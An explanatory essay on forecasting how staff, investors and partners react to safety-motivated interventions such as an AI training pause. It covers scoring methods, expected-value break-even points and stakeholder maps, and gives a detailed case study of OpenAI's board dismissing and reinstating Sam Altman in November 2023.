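# Forecasting how staff, investors and partners will react to a safety-motivated intervention

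## What a forecast of stakeholder reactions has to predict

Forecasting stakeholder reactions means estimating, before a decision takes effect, how the people it depends on will respond. The estimate is most useful when those people can undo the decision. Suppose the board of an AI company is considering a three-month pause in training its next model because it doubts that the company can control the model safely. The board can legally order the pause, but it cannot make it last on its own. Researchers can resign and take the work to a competitor. Investors can withhold the next round of funding. The cloud company that rents out the chips can end the contract, and a government that wants the model can overrule the board. Such reactions vary widely. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and the company reinstated him within a week. Shares in its rival Anthropic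 rose on the news of a safety delay in November 2026, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

A *safety-motivated intervention* is a pause, restriction, rule or leadership change made at least partly to reduce a risk of harm. The definition includes "at least partly" because motives are usually mixed and people argue about them afterwards. A *stakeholder* is a person or group that a decision affects, or that can affect whether it stands. Both voting shareholders and cloud suppliers with no vote can be stakeholders. *Backlash* is organised or widespread action against an intervention, such as resignations, withdrawn money, lawsuits, non-compliance or repeal, and does not include mere grumbling. *Reversal* is the undoing of all or the main part of an intervention by those who made it or by someone who can overrule them.

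Backlash and reversal are easy to confuse, so a board should forecast them separately. For example, a board might estimate a 40% chance of backlash, a 50% chance of reversal if backlash occurs, and a 5% chance of reversal if it doesn't (the directors might lose their nerve). The overall chance of reversal is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 23%. Anyone who mistakes the 40% chance of backlash for the chance that the pause will fail overestimates the chance of failure by almost a factor of two.

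### Questions that somebody can score

"Will there be backlash?" is too vague to forecast. Two directors could give opposite answers, watch the same events, and both claim to have been right. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, call this a proto-question, meaning one whose general intent is clear but which nobody could settle objectively. They built a system of AI agents that turned 14,073 proto-questions into precise forecasting questions, of which only 1,499 passed strict filters for quality, ambiguity and duplication. People also find it hard to write precise questions. On Metaculus, a forecasting site whose questions humans write, about 8% of questions are annulled.

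A scorable question needs an event, a size, a deadline and a source for the answer. For the training pause, a board might write these:

| Stakeholder | Question | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Will more than 10% of staff sign a public protest within seven days? | The published letter and the payroll count |
| Investors | Will any investor withdraw money it has already committed within 30 days? | The finance department's records |
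| Partners | Will the main cloud supplier give notice to end its contract before the pause ends? | The contract file |
| Governments | Will a court or agency order the company to resume training within three months? | The published order |
| Anyone | Will training restart before the announced date? | The company's computing logs |

When a question fails, the problem tends to be in the right-hand column. An expert who checked 100 of the generated questions by hand for Bosse and colleagues found three that needed annulling, all because the data to settle them was unavailable. The 10% threshold in the staff question is also a choice. A company can probably withstand a protest by a tenth of its staff but probably not one by nine-tenths, so the board learns more from separate forecasts at 10%, 30% and 60%.

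Each answer must also be a *conditional forecast*, the probability of an event if someone takes a given action. The board needs at least two, one assuming the pause and one assuming business as usual. If 4% of researchers would leave in an ordinary quarter and 6% would leave during a pause, the pause accounts for two of the six percentage points. Decision markets formalise this comparison. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes them as a set of prediction markets, in which people trade on whether an event will happen, combined with a rule that turns the resulting forecasts into a decision. Each possible action gets its own market, but only the chosen action produces an outcome. If the board always picks the option that looks best, traders can make a rival option look worse without losing money if they are wrong about it. Choosing partly at random can restore the incentive to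 be honest, but few boards will decide on a training pause that way.

Inside a company, the people with the best information often care about the result. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) gives the example of a hiring committee member who misreports the odds that a candidate will take another job, to steer the offer towards a favourite. A research director who warns that half the team will quit if training stops may be giving an honest forecast or arguing against the pause.

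Forecasters base their starting estimate on how often an outcome occurred in a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose work underlies the method, found that people who reason only from the details of their own plan tend to be too optimistic. But every case belongs to many classes. The pause is a product delay, a board overriding its managers, and a safety rule that costs shareholders money. If organisations reversed 5% of the decisions in one of those classes and 40% in another, the board cannot calculate which figure to start from. The forecaster has to argue for a class, and where the argument is weak it is better to report both numbers.

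The usual way to grade forecasts is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts. Lower scores are better. A 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% and says so expects a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, compared with 0.10 for saying 0% and 0.13 for saying 30%.

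About 29% of the 1,499 questions came out yes, so a forecaster who answered 29% to every question would score roughly 0.21. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, scored 0.134. Bosse and colleagues also found that breaking a question into subquestions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, which modestly supports the kind of decomposition that produced the 23% above. But their questions were about regulators, courts, markets and hurricanes, and a staff revolt may be harder to predict.

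The score has two limits that matter to boards. It separates forecasters poorly when events are rare. If one pause in fifty ends in reversal, always forecasting 0% scores 0.0200 and the correct forecast of 2% scores 0.0196. A single outcome also can't test a probability, because events with a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. Even telling a good 70% forecast from a bad 60% one takes results from many questions. A board may face a decision like the training pause only once, so it has to judge its forecaster by how the forecaster's method has scored on other people's decisions.

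### What the probability is worth

Say that the pause is worth 100 to the board if it stands, in whatever units the board uses for harm avoided. Say that it costs 60 if somebody reverses it, since the company then has the resignations and the quarrel without the pause. Writing *p* for the chance of reversal, the expected value is

100 × (1 − *p*) − 60 × *p* = 100 − 160*p*.

If *p* is the chance that the pause is reversed, its expected value is 100 − 160*p*, which is 84 when *p* is 10% and 4 when *p* is 60%. Suppose a milder measure, such as a longer round of testing before release, is worth 43 and nobody would bother to fight it. The pause is better than the milder measure only if *p* is below about 36%, and it is worse than doing nothing if *p* is above 62.5%.

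The forecast has to be accurate only near the point where the decision changes. Raising the estimate from 5% to 20% doesn't change what the board should do, but raising it from 30% to 40% does. The break-even point is only as reliable as the values used to calculate it. If the loss from a failed pause were 160 instead of 60, because it would discredit every later attempt, the pause would stop being the better option at about 22%.

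The chance of reversal also depends on how the board carries out the pause. The best evidence comes from workplace smoking bans. *Using Socially Fair Treatment to Promote Acceptance of a Work-Site Smoking Ban* (Greenberg, 1994) studied 732 clerical workers who heard their employer's ban announced in different ways. The speakers varied in how thoroughly they explained the ban and how much concern they showed for the people it would inconvenience. Thorough reasons and greater concern each raised acceptance, and together they raised it further. Heavy smokers accepted the ban least, but their acceptance rose the most when they heard both. The presentation made no difference to nonsmokers. How the employer announced the ban therefore mattered to the people who stood to lose something, and such people are the most likely to organise against a rule.

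Greenberg's workers filled in their questionnaires immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the effect lasted. Rodell and Colquitt (2009) followed a smoking ban for longer. How fair employees expected the ban to be, together with how fair they found their supervisors in general, predicted how fair it felt three months after it began. Fair personal treatment in turn predicted how much other people saw them support it. Both results fit the wider research that Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) reviewed in *An integrative framework*, in which people react both to what they get and to how fair the procedure was, including whether they could present their case beforehand. None of these studies measured whether a decision was reversed, and a researcher with valuable shares has more at stake than an employee facing a smoking ban. Still, a small effect could change which measure comes out ahead.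 If a better-run announcement cut the chance of reversal from 40% to 30%, the pause would go from 36 to 52 and overtake the milder measure. The conditional forecast should therefore say how the board acts as well as what it does, as in "if the board pauses training *and* gives staff the evidence first".

### Missed backlash and needless retreat

A board can fail to foresee a backlash, or it can abandon a sound measure for fear of a backlash that would have been weak. In the example, the two mistakes lead to nearly equal losses. If the board estimates 10% when the true figure is 60%, it orders the pause and gets an expected 4 instead of 43, a loss of 39. With the estimate and the true figure reversed, it gets 43 instead of 84, a loss of 41.

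Missed backlashes are easier to observe than needless retreats. Suppose 100 boards each consider such a pause. Sixty go ahead, and 12 of those pauses collapse publicly. The other 40 boards drop the idea, although only 10 of their pauses would have failed. At that 25% chance of reversal, a pause was worth 60 and the milder measure 43, so all 40 boards chose the worse option, and 30 pauses that would have stood never happened. Anyone who later collects cases will find the 12 missed backlashes but none of the needless retreats, and will conclude that boards are too bold.

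The numbers are invented, but public health researchers have run into the same problem with real governments. Milsom, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *International investment liberalization, transnational corporations and NCD prevention policy non-decisions*, reviewed 89 sources on whether fear of claims by foreign investors stops governments from regulating tobacco, alcohol and unhealthy food. They found very few empirical analyses, largely because it is hard, they argued, to study decisions that governments never made.

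The clearest case in their review is plain packaging, which strips logos and brand colours from cigarette packs. When Canada proposed it in the 1990s, tobacco companies argued that it would amount to seizing their trademarks and would entitle them to hundreds of millions of dollars under a trade agreement. That threat was a major reason parliament dropped the plan. Australia introduced plain packaging two decades later. *Protecting noncommunicable disease prevention policy in trade and investment agreements* reports that New Zealand held back its own law while it waited for the disputes over Australia's. South Africa waited too, according to officials and others whom Milsom, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed for *Do international trade and investment agreements generate regulatory chill in public health*. *Tobacco control policies in the 21st century* reports that every challenge to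 the Australian law failed, in the country's High Court in 2012, before an investment tribunal in 2015 and at the World Trade Organization in 2020.

The waiting governments' retreat may have been reasonable at the time, even if it proved needless. The investment tribunal found for Australia on jurisdiction and never ruled on the substance, and defending such a case costs a state more than $8 million on average. No one knows how common such retreats are. An earlier study of regulators in Canada and elsewhere, which Milsom and colleagues cite, found little sign of them. Plain packaging is unusual because Australia's case gave the other governments an actual outcome where before they had only guesses.

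Companies rarely provide that comparison, and their decisions to back away from an intervention tend to become public through lawsuits and leaks. According to a campaign group's summary of an unsealed court filing against Meta (Tech Oversight, 2025), the company's growth team concluded by 2020 that making teenagers' accounts private by default would lose it 1.5 million teen users. Meta made teenagers' Instagram accounts private automatically in September 2024, and five senators demanded an explanation for the delay in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (*Senators ask Meta why it waited so long*). Meta reports that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 have stayed within the new restrictions. This is weak evidence that the feared backlash never arrived, because users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings and the percentage leaves out anybody who quit Instagram.

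OpenAI's watermarking tool is harder still to classify. The tool hides a pattern in ChatGPT's output so that software can identify the text. *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2024) described it as reportedly ready for release after two years of internal argument. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, quoted the Wall Street Journal's account of OpenAI's April 2023 surveys. People worldwide favoured a detection tool by four to one, but nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. People often don't do what they tell surveys they will, so the threatened loss may have been exaggerated. But Willison thought watermarks would achieve little while cheats could switch to another company's model. If so, OpenAI gave up little by holding the tool back, and the decision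 was not an error.

Missing cases also distort reference classes. Boards mostly go ahead with measures when they expect no serious backlash, so the reversal rate among those measures probably understates the risk for one that alarms everyone considering it. Press coverage biases the rate upward, because journalists are more likely to report a pause that collapses than one that runs its course. There is no good estimate of which effect is larger.

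### Whether the opponents are right

Estimating a 60% chance that staff will revolt over a pause is different from judging whether the pause is a good idea, but directors under pressure easily confuse the two. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein examines this distinction for courts in *If People Would Be Outraged by their Rulings, Should Judges Care* (2007). He describes two ways public outrage can matter to a judge. It can be a consequence to weigh, because a ruling that provokes enough anger may defeat its own purpose. It can also be evidence, because if most people think a ruling is wrong, perhaps it is.

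In the board's calculation, anger that could force a reversal raises *p*, while an objection that reveals a flaw in the case for pausing lowers the 100. For example, a researcher might point out that the alarming result came from a faulty test. If the board raises *p* and lowers the 100 because of the same protest, without checking whether the objection is right, it counts the protest twice.

Sunstein argues that opposition is much weaker evidence that a decision is wrong when the opponents share a bias or copy one another. Staff whose shares would lose value in a pause have an obvious bias. If fifty people sign a protest letter and five hundred more sign out of loyalty, the extra signatures help a board judge whether it will survive the week, but they are very weak evidence about whether the model is safe. Sunstein also warns that judges may be bad at predicting outrage, and that the habit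 of trying may lead to "undue timidity". He would still let them consider outrage in rare but important cases, where ignoring it would make a ruling futile or perverse.

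## OpenAI in November 2023: what the board expected and what happened

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back the following Tuesday. Failed forecasts inside companies usually stay private, but Elon Musk, who had helped to found and fund OpenAI, sued the company and Altman over its turn towards profit. Lawyers in *Musk v. Altman* questioned most of the people involved in the dismissal under oath in 2025 and 2026. The witnesses were recalling events long after everyone knew the result, and several had money or a reputation at stake, but their testimony still allows a fairly detailed comparison of what the directors expected with what happened.

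### What the board could and couldn't do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors and pay them a capped return, but the nonprofit's board kept control. Investors had no vote on who ran the company. *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 based on Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, explains that this structure put the mission of benefiting humanity above investors' profits.

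In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Removing Altman took a majority of four votes, exactly the number that Sutskever and the independent directors had. OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair, and according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the four had acted within their "broad discretion".

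But the board could not make anyone come to work. Many employees held equity, and press reports at the time described a pending sale that would let them sell some of it to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A crisis put that money at risk. Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested shares, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He testified that he had not worried about losing them, but employees who were counting on the sale, for example to buy a house, may have worried more.

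Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. During the crisis, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), The Verge's coverage of the trial, reports his explanation of the phrase. "Below" meant the computing power, "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and "around" meant the interface through which other software uses the models. Nadella wanted to reassure customers that they would be fine if OpenAI disappeared. The same facts meant that Microsoft could survive a quarrel with the board more easily than the board could.

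The board also needed a senior executive to take over that Friday and persuade everyone else to stay. It chose Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

### From the vote to the reinstatement

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). Sutskever told Altman by video call the next day. Altman testified that he warned the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they answered that it was too late to stop it (Lopatto, 2026).

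Over the weekend hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman, and the directors talked about bringing him back. They also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever recalled that these talks ended very quickly, after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", which suggests the board had not worked out its options beforehand. On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch.

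On Monday, staff released a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. It had about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives a count of more than 730. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman's ousting* (2023).

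| Date | Events | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 16 November | Four directors sign the dismissal | No letter yet |
| Friday 17 November | The board announces it; Brockman quits | No letter yet |
| Saturday 18 November | Talks about Altman's return and about Anthropic | No letter yet |
| Sunday 19 November | The board restates its decision and picks Shear | Letter not yet public |
| Monday 20 November, morning | Staff publish the letter; Sutskever signs | About 500 (65%) |
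| Monday 20 November, afternoon | More staff sign | Over 700 (91%), then over 730 (95%) |
| Monday 20 November, end of day | Three directors hold out | 747 (97%) |
| Tuesday 21 November | The board agrees to rehire Altman and Brockman | Over 750 in the final count |

Threshold models, in which each person joins once enough others have, describe this kind of increase. But the board had evidence of trouble well before Monday. By the time it chose Shear, OpenAI's president had resigned and much of the workforce was publicly supporting Altman.

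### What the directors expected

The most direct evidence comes from Sutskever's deposition of 1 October 2025. A lawyer read him a sentence from a Wall Street Journal article that said he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. Sutskever replied that he had not expected them to cheer or "to feel strongly either way" (page 312 of the transcript). He answered only "That's what I thought" when the lawyer asked why.

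He was speaking for himself, but WilmerHale similarly found that the board as a whole had believed removing Altman would ease the company's management problems and "did not anticipate" that it would destabilise the company. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said a little more mildly that the old board had not anticipated "some of the instability" (quoted in OODAloop, 2024). Toner told the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the aim had been "to strengthen OpenAI", according to Fortune (2023).

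None of these statements is a probability, so they can't be scored properly, but they can be compared with a question a board might have written down, such as whether more than 10% of staff would sign a public protest within seven days. More than 10% had signed by the third day. A director who had put the chance at 5% would have a Brier score of 0.90, against 0.25 for someone who said 50%. One bad score proves little, but a forecaster who expected no strong feelings would have done just as badly with the threshold at 30%, 60% or 90%.

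The same exercise shows how a sensible list of questions can leave out the most important event. A board worried about its cloud supplier would naturally ask whether Microsoft might end the contract. But correctly forecasting that the contract would survive would not have prepared a director for Microsoft's offer, by Monday morning, to hire the entire staff.

### Two informants

The independent directors had asked Sutskever for evidence about Altman's conduct, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. Several passages were about what Altman had said to other executives, but Sutskever had not checked them with those executives. He testified that doing so "didn't occur to me". He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he did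 not know whether anyone had. By 2025 he regarded second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

The board had gathered a great deal of information about whether to remove Altman, but apparently very little about what would happen next. Murati may well have been right about him, and she stood by her criticisms at the trial. But evidence that he misled his deputies didn't show that 770 employees wanted him gone. Most of them had probably never been in the meetings Murati complained about, and they knew Altman mainly as the person who led the company while it became famous and their shares became valuable.

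The independent directors' distance from the staff can't fully explain the board's error. Sutskever saw Toner and McCauley at the office about as often as the board met, but he worked there himself and had helped found the company, and he misjudged the reaction as badly as anyone.

It would have helped the board most to know beforehand what Murati would do. She was a main source of the complaints and the person the board had chosen to calm the staff, so the plan depended on her defending it. She didn't, and Toner testified that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. Toner said Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". By Sunday night Murati was texting Altman that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and her name was first on the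 staff letter.

Murati gave a different explanation, reported in the same live coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She testified that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process anyone could trust. Either way, the directors could have learned a lot by asking her before the vote whether she would tell the staff on Friday that she had given them evidence and supported the removal. Asking her would have added little risk of a leak, since Sutskever testified that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time", according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof of alleged Altman dishonesty* (2026). If she had hesitated, the directors would have known that they had no interim chief executive they could rely on.

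### Secrecy, and the case for it

Sutskever sent his memo only to the independent directors, and he used a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he did not send it to Altman because, if Altman had learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

This is the directors' best defence for consulting nobody, and a serious one. Losing one vote would have ended the attempt. They also had recent reason to think that Altman would interfere with the board's membership. After Toner published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI, Altman told Sutskever that another director thought she should resign. That director denied saying so, according to testimony that Field and Lopatto reported. Sutskever had at one point supported removing Toner, so the majority was not secure. It lasted until he signed the staff letter, three days after the announcement.

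Whether secrecy was wise depends on how likely a surprise dismissal was to stand, which the board misjudged. Suppose, using invented numbers, that telling Microsoft and a few executives in advance would have given Altman a 60% chance of blocking the dismissal, and that if he failed, the better preparation would have made it 70% likely to stand. Consultation then succeeds 28% of the time (0.4 × 0.7). A director who thinks a surprise dismissal will stand 80% of the time should keep quiet. But if the true figure is 10%, consultation is almost three times as likely to succeed, and secrecy is better only if Altman's chance of blocking the move was more than about 86%. The argument that Altman would have stopped the board if warned is therefore incomplete, because it ignores the chance that a surprise dismissal would also fail, as this one did when the staff and Microsoft opposed it.

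The directors could have learned a good deal without giving away their plan. They could have read the Microsoft agreements, worked out what a typical employee stood to gain from the share sale, and asked an outside adviser who would call within the hour. They could also have asked staff for their views without revealing what they intended to do. The need to surprise Altman doesn't explain why Nadella had no notice at all. He testified that he learned of the decision when someone pulled him out of a meeting, The Wealth Advisor reported. A call an hour before the announcement would have given Altman little time to organise, although the directors might have lost some control of the news.

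The board seems to have spent very little time thinking about what would follow Altman's removal, although Sutskever had been considering it for at least a year. He said he was waiting until a majority of directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which eventually happened after a series of departures. Yet he also called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". In *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, an account of his trial testimony, he also faults the legal advice that the board accepted. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

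### An accurate statement that explained little

In its announcement, the board wrote that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this had made its job harder. WilmerHale judged that the announcement accurately described the board's reasons. The announcement gave no examples, although the directors had 52 pages of alleged ones, and people online soon came up with their own theories.

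Nadella, whose support mattered most, asked for reasons and testified that he never got a clear answer. "Amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he said of OpenAI that week, according to Courthouse News. The directors may have held back partly to protect Murati, since so many of their examples came from her. If so, relying on one informant also limited what they could tell everyone else.

This weakness was probably the easiest to foresee. Anyone who reads that a chief executive was not candid will ask what he lied about, and the directors could have tested the draft on one discreet outsider. Nearly thirty years earlier, Greenberg had also found in his study of a smoking ban that reasons and visible concern matter most to those with the most to lose. OpenAI's staff had a lot to lose, and the board gave them no reasons and showed them no concern.

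It is less clear how much a fuller statement would have changed. The staff complained in their letter about "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", so they at least wanted to be seen objecting to how the board had acted. But people worried about the value of their shares have good reason to talk about process instead. Evidence of serious deception might have won over some of the staff and persuaded Nadella to wait, but everyone would still have taken the share sale into account.

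### Microsoft's job offer

Nadella offered to hire Altman and Brockman, and then anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow them. He testified that he feared a mass departure and wanted to stop the two men from starting a new company or joining a competitor such as Google or Musk's xAI.

The revolt began before Microsoft announced that it would take the staff. Brockman had resigned on the Friday, and the heart emojis and the talks about Altman's return came over the weekend. But Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave much more believable. Hundreds of people quitting separately would each have had to find a job and would have scattered across the industry. The offer meant they could leave together and carry on the same work under the same boss.

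It also gave people a reason to sign even if they didn't especially want Altman back. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's policy and on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks), told the jury she signed because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Sutskever changed sides for a related reason. After the offer and the staff's threat, he concluded that the company "would be destroyed" unless he supported Altman's return, as Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*. The 747 signatures are a much better measure of how many people wanted the board to back down than of how many admired Altman.

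The board probably could not have predicted the offer in the form it took. Nadella was improvising, and on the Thursday a forecast that Microsoft would offer to employ all of OpenAI by Monday would have looked far-fetched. But the general danger was visible. Microsoft had billions of dollars and several products that depended on these researchers, so it was always likely to act to keep them. Other employers were interested too. On the Monday morning Murati warned Nadella about losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Even without predicting Microsoft's role, the directors could have asked where Altman and Brockman would be working a week later and who would go with them. A pre-mortem, in which planners imagine that their plan has failed and write down why, would very likely have raised that question.

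The board was also hard to predict. On Sunday night Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send the directors the staff letter. She told him that it "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits". She had some grounds for thinking so, since Sutskever testified that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. Threatening to destroy the company has little effect on directors who would accept that outcome. Sutskever would not accept it, and after the board lost his vote, the other three directors held out through Monday and gave way on Tuesday. Any estimate of the chance of reversal has to include the chance that the people who made the decision will abandon it. Murati was dealing with those people directly, and her prediction was proved wrong within two days.

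Microsoft also influenced the choice of the next board. Nadella acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two. He described their input as suggestions.

### The dispute over motive

It is unclear whether the dismissal was motivated by safety. WilmerHale attributed it to a loss of trust between the board and Altman, and found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over repeated problems with his honesty and openness and over his "resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman answered "I believe so" when Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he was completely trustworthy.

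These accounts are more similar than they seem, because the board does not act out of fear of a particular model in any of them. They differ over why candour mattered. The nonprofit board existed to oversee a company whose technology might become dangerous, and the former directors argue that it could not do so if its chief executive misled it. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter.

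Some of the alleged untruths also concerned safety procedures. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and that she did not believe this was true (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the release of GPT-4 in India had also alarmed the board.

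Some evidence points the other way. Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". Sutskever conceded in his deposition that he had not really known whether Altman wanted the model reviewed, only what Murati had told him. WilmerHale's finding carries weight because the firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. But its client was a committee of the board that replaced the one under review, and OpenAI published only a summary of the report.

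The dismissal counts as a safety-motivated intervention on the directors' account, since they acted partly to restore oversight of a risky technology, but probably not on WilmerHale's. For predicting how staff will react, the directors' private reasons matter less than what they told people. Their announcement contained nothing about safety, so employees could not weigh the danger. November 2023 is therefore a fairly good reference case for a board thinking of removing a popular founder without explanation, but a poor one for a company that pauses training and shows its researchers the test results that worried it.

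## Mapping stakeholders and testing the maps

OpenAI's four directors correctly counted the votes they needed to dismiss Altman, but they misjudged how people without a vote would react. A *stakeholder map* is the usual tool for finding such people before a decision. It lists the stakeholders and sorts them by how much attention each one needs. Some political scientists use much the same information to calculate a forecast. These calculations are easier to test than the maps, and the simplest ones have mostly done best in tests.

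### Drawing the map

*Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) describes the usual procedure, in which the mapper identifies stakeholders by role, works out what each wants, and judges what kind of power each has and how much. For a board considering a training pause, the list might start with researchers, investors, the cloud supplier and the government. It helps to split any group whose members want different things. A researcher who is about to sell shares and an analyst hired to work on safety are both "staff", but a pause affects them differently.

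Many mappers then place each name on a *power–interest grid*, also known as Mendelow's matrix. The grid sorts stakeholders into four boxes by whether their power over the decision and their interest in it are high or low. The standard advice is to work closely with people who have a lot of both, keep the powerful but uninterested satisfied, keep the interested but weak informed, and check on everyone else occasionally.

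The grid sorts stakeholders by power and interest but doesn't show whether they support the intervention. Two investors can both rank high on power and interest while one supports a pause and the other is preparing to sue over it. The mapper also has to estimate people's interest before placing them, so any mistake about how they will react carries over into the grid. Sutskever would presumably have rated OpenAI's employees as powerful but uninterested, and the grid would still have looked reasonable.

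Mitchell and colleagues thought power and interest left out too much, and proposed three attributes. *Power* is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise do, through force, money or symbolic pressure such as publicity. *Legitimacy* is a general perception that a stakeholder's actions are proper by the norms of its society. A claim has *urgency* if the stakeholder finds delay unacceptable and considers the matter important. Treating each attribute as present or absent gives seven classes. The right-hand column adds invented examples for the training pause.

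| Attributes | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Dormant | A former chief executive with many friends on the staff |
| Legitimacy | Discretionary | A charity that uses the company's models free of charge |
| Urgency | Demanding | A lone protester outside the office |
| Power and legitimacy | Dominant | Investors who are content for now |
| Power and urgency | Dangerous | Hackers who threaten to leak the model |
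| Legitimacy and urgency | Dependent | A small customer whose product needs the new model |
| All three | Definitive | Researchers who are ready to resign |

This model predicts how managers will behave, not how stakeholders will react. The more of the attributes managers see in a stakeholder, the higher the priority they will give it. Mitchell and colleagues call that priority "salience", but forecasters use the word for how much a stakeholder cares about an issue compared with its other concerns. Because the prediction depends on what managers perceive, it could be correct even when a board is making a disastrous mistake. If the directors haven't noticed that the staff feel strongly, the model predicts that they will give the staff too little attention.

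Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that having both power and an urgent claim encourages stakeholders to act unilaterally, and that dismissed employees may look dormant but can still go to court or to the press.

Mitchell and colleagues' examples explain events that had already happened. In 1993, after share prices fell, shareholders of IBM, General Motors and three other large American companies turned against the top managers, who lost their jobs. In the model's terms, the shareholders had gained urgency. Forecasting this a year earlier would have required knowing that the shares would fall and that the owners would not tolerate it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't predict when a claim will become urgent, and they left it to later researchers to make the attributes measurable.

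### Whether mappers agree

There is little evidence on whether two people would draw the same map, or on whether stakeholders behave as their place on a map suggests. Corazza, Cottafava and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting stakeholder ecosystems through relational stakeholder theory*, interviewed 21 managers of the company in charge of building the high-speed railway between Turin and Lyon, which has been in dispute for about 30 years. They compared the stakeholders the managers called most important with a ranking calculated from the network of actors that emerged from the same interviews. The two differed markedly, so the ranking method matters a good deal even when the informants stay the same. The comparison can't show which ranking was better, because neither is a record of what the railway's opponents did.

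Experts also disagree about power. Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, reproduces the answers of 18 informants who rated the power of the EU's institutions from 0 to 100. For laws on which the European Parliament only gives an opinion, their ratings ranged from 0 to 75 for the Parliament and from 10 to 100 for the European Commission, which proposes the laws. Estimates for individual member states varied widely too, and Golub suspects that the informants had different policy areas in mind. The informants knew the institutions, and treaties set out the formal powers they were judging. Someone rating the power of a company's research staff has much less information.

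Judging stakeholders by their formal power can mislead even when everyone agrees on who holds it, because weak stakeholders can find strong allies. *Why communicators keep underestimating influential stakeholders* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Influence, gives the example of Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund that won three seats on ExxonMobil's board in 2021 by persuading much larger investors to support it. The fund owned about 0.02% of the company's shares, so a map based on shareholdings would have put it near the bottom. The article still calls the power–interest grid and the three-attribute model invaluable, but it tests neither and concedes that such frameworks "were never designed to predict every shift in stakeholder behaviour".

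Making a map is probably worth an afternoon anyway, because it can reveal a stakeholder or a role that nobody had considered. At OpenAI, that might have been Microsoft's role as a possible employer of the staff.

### Turning the map into a number

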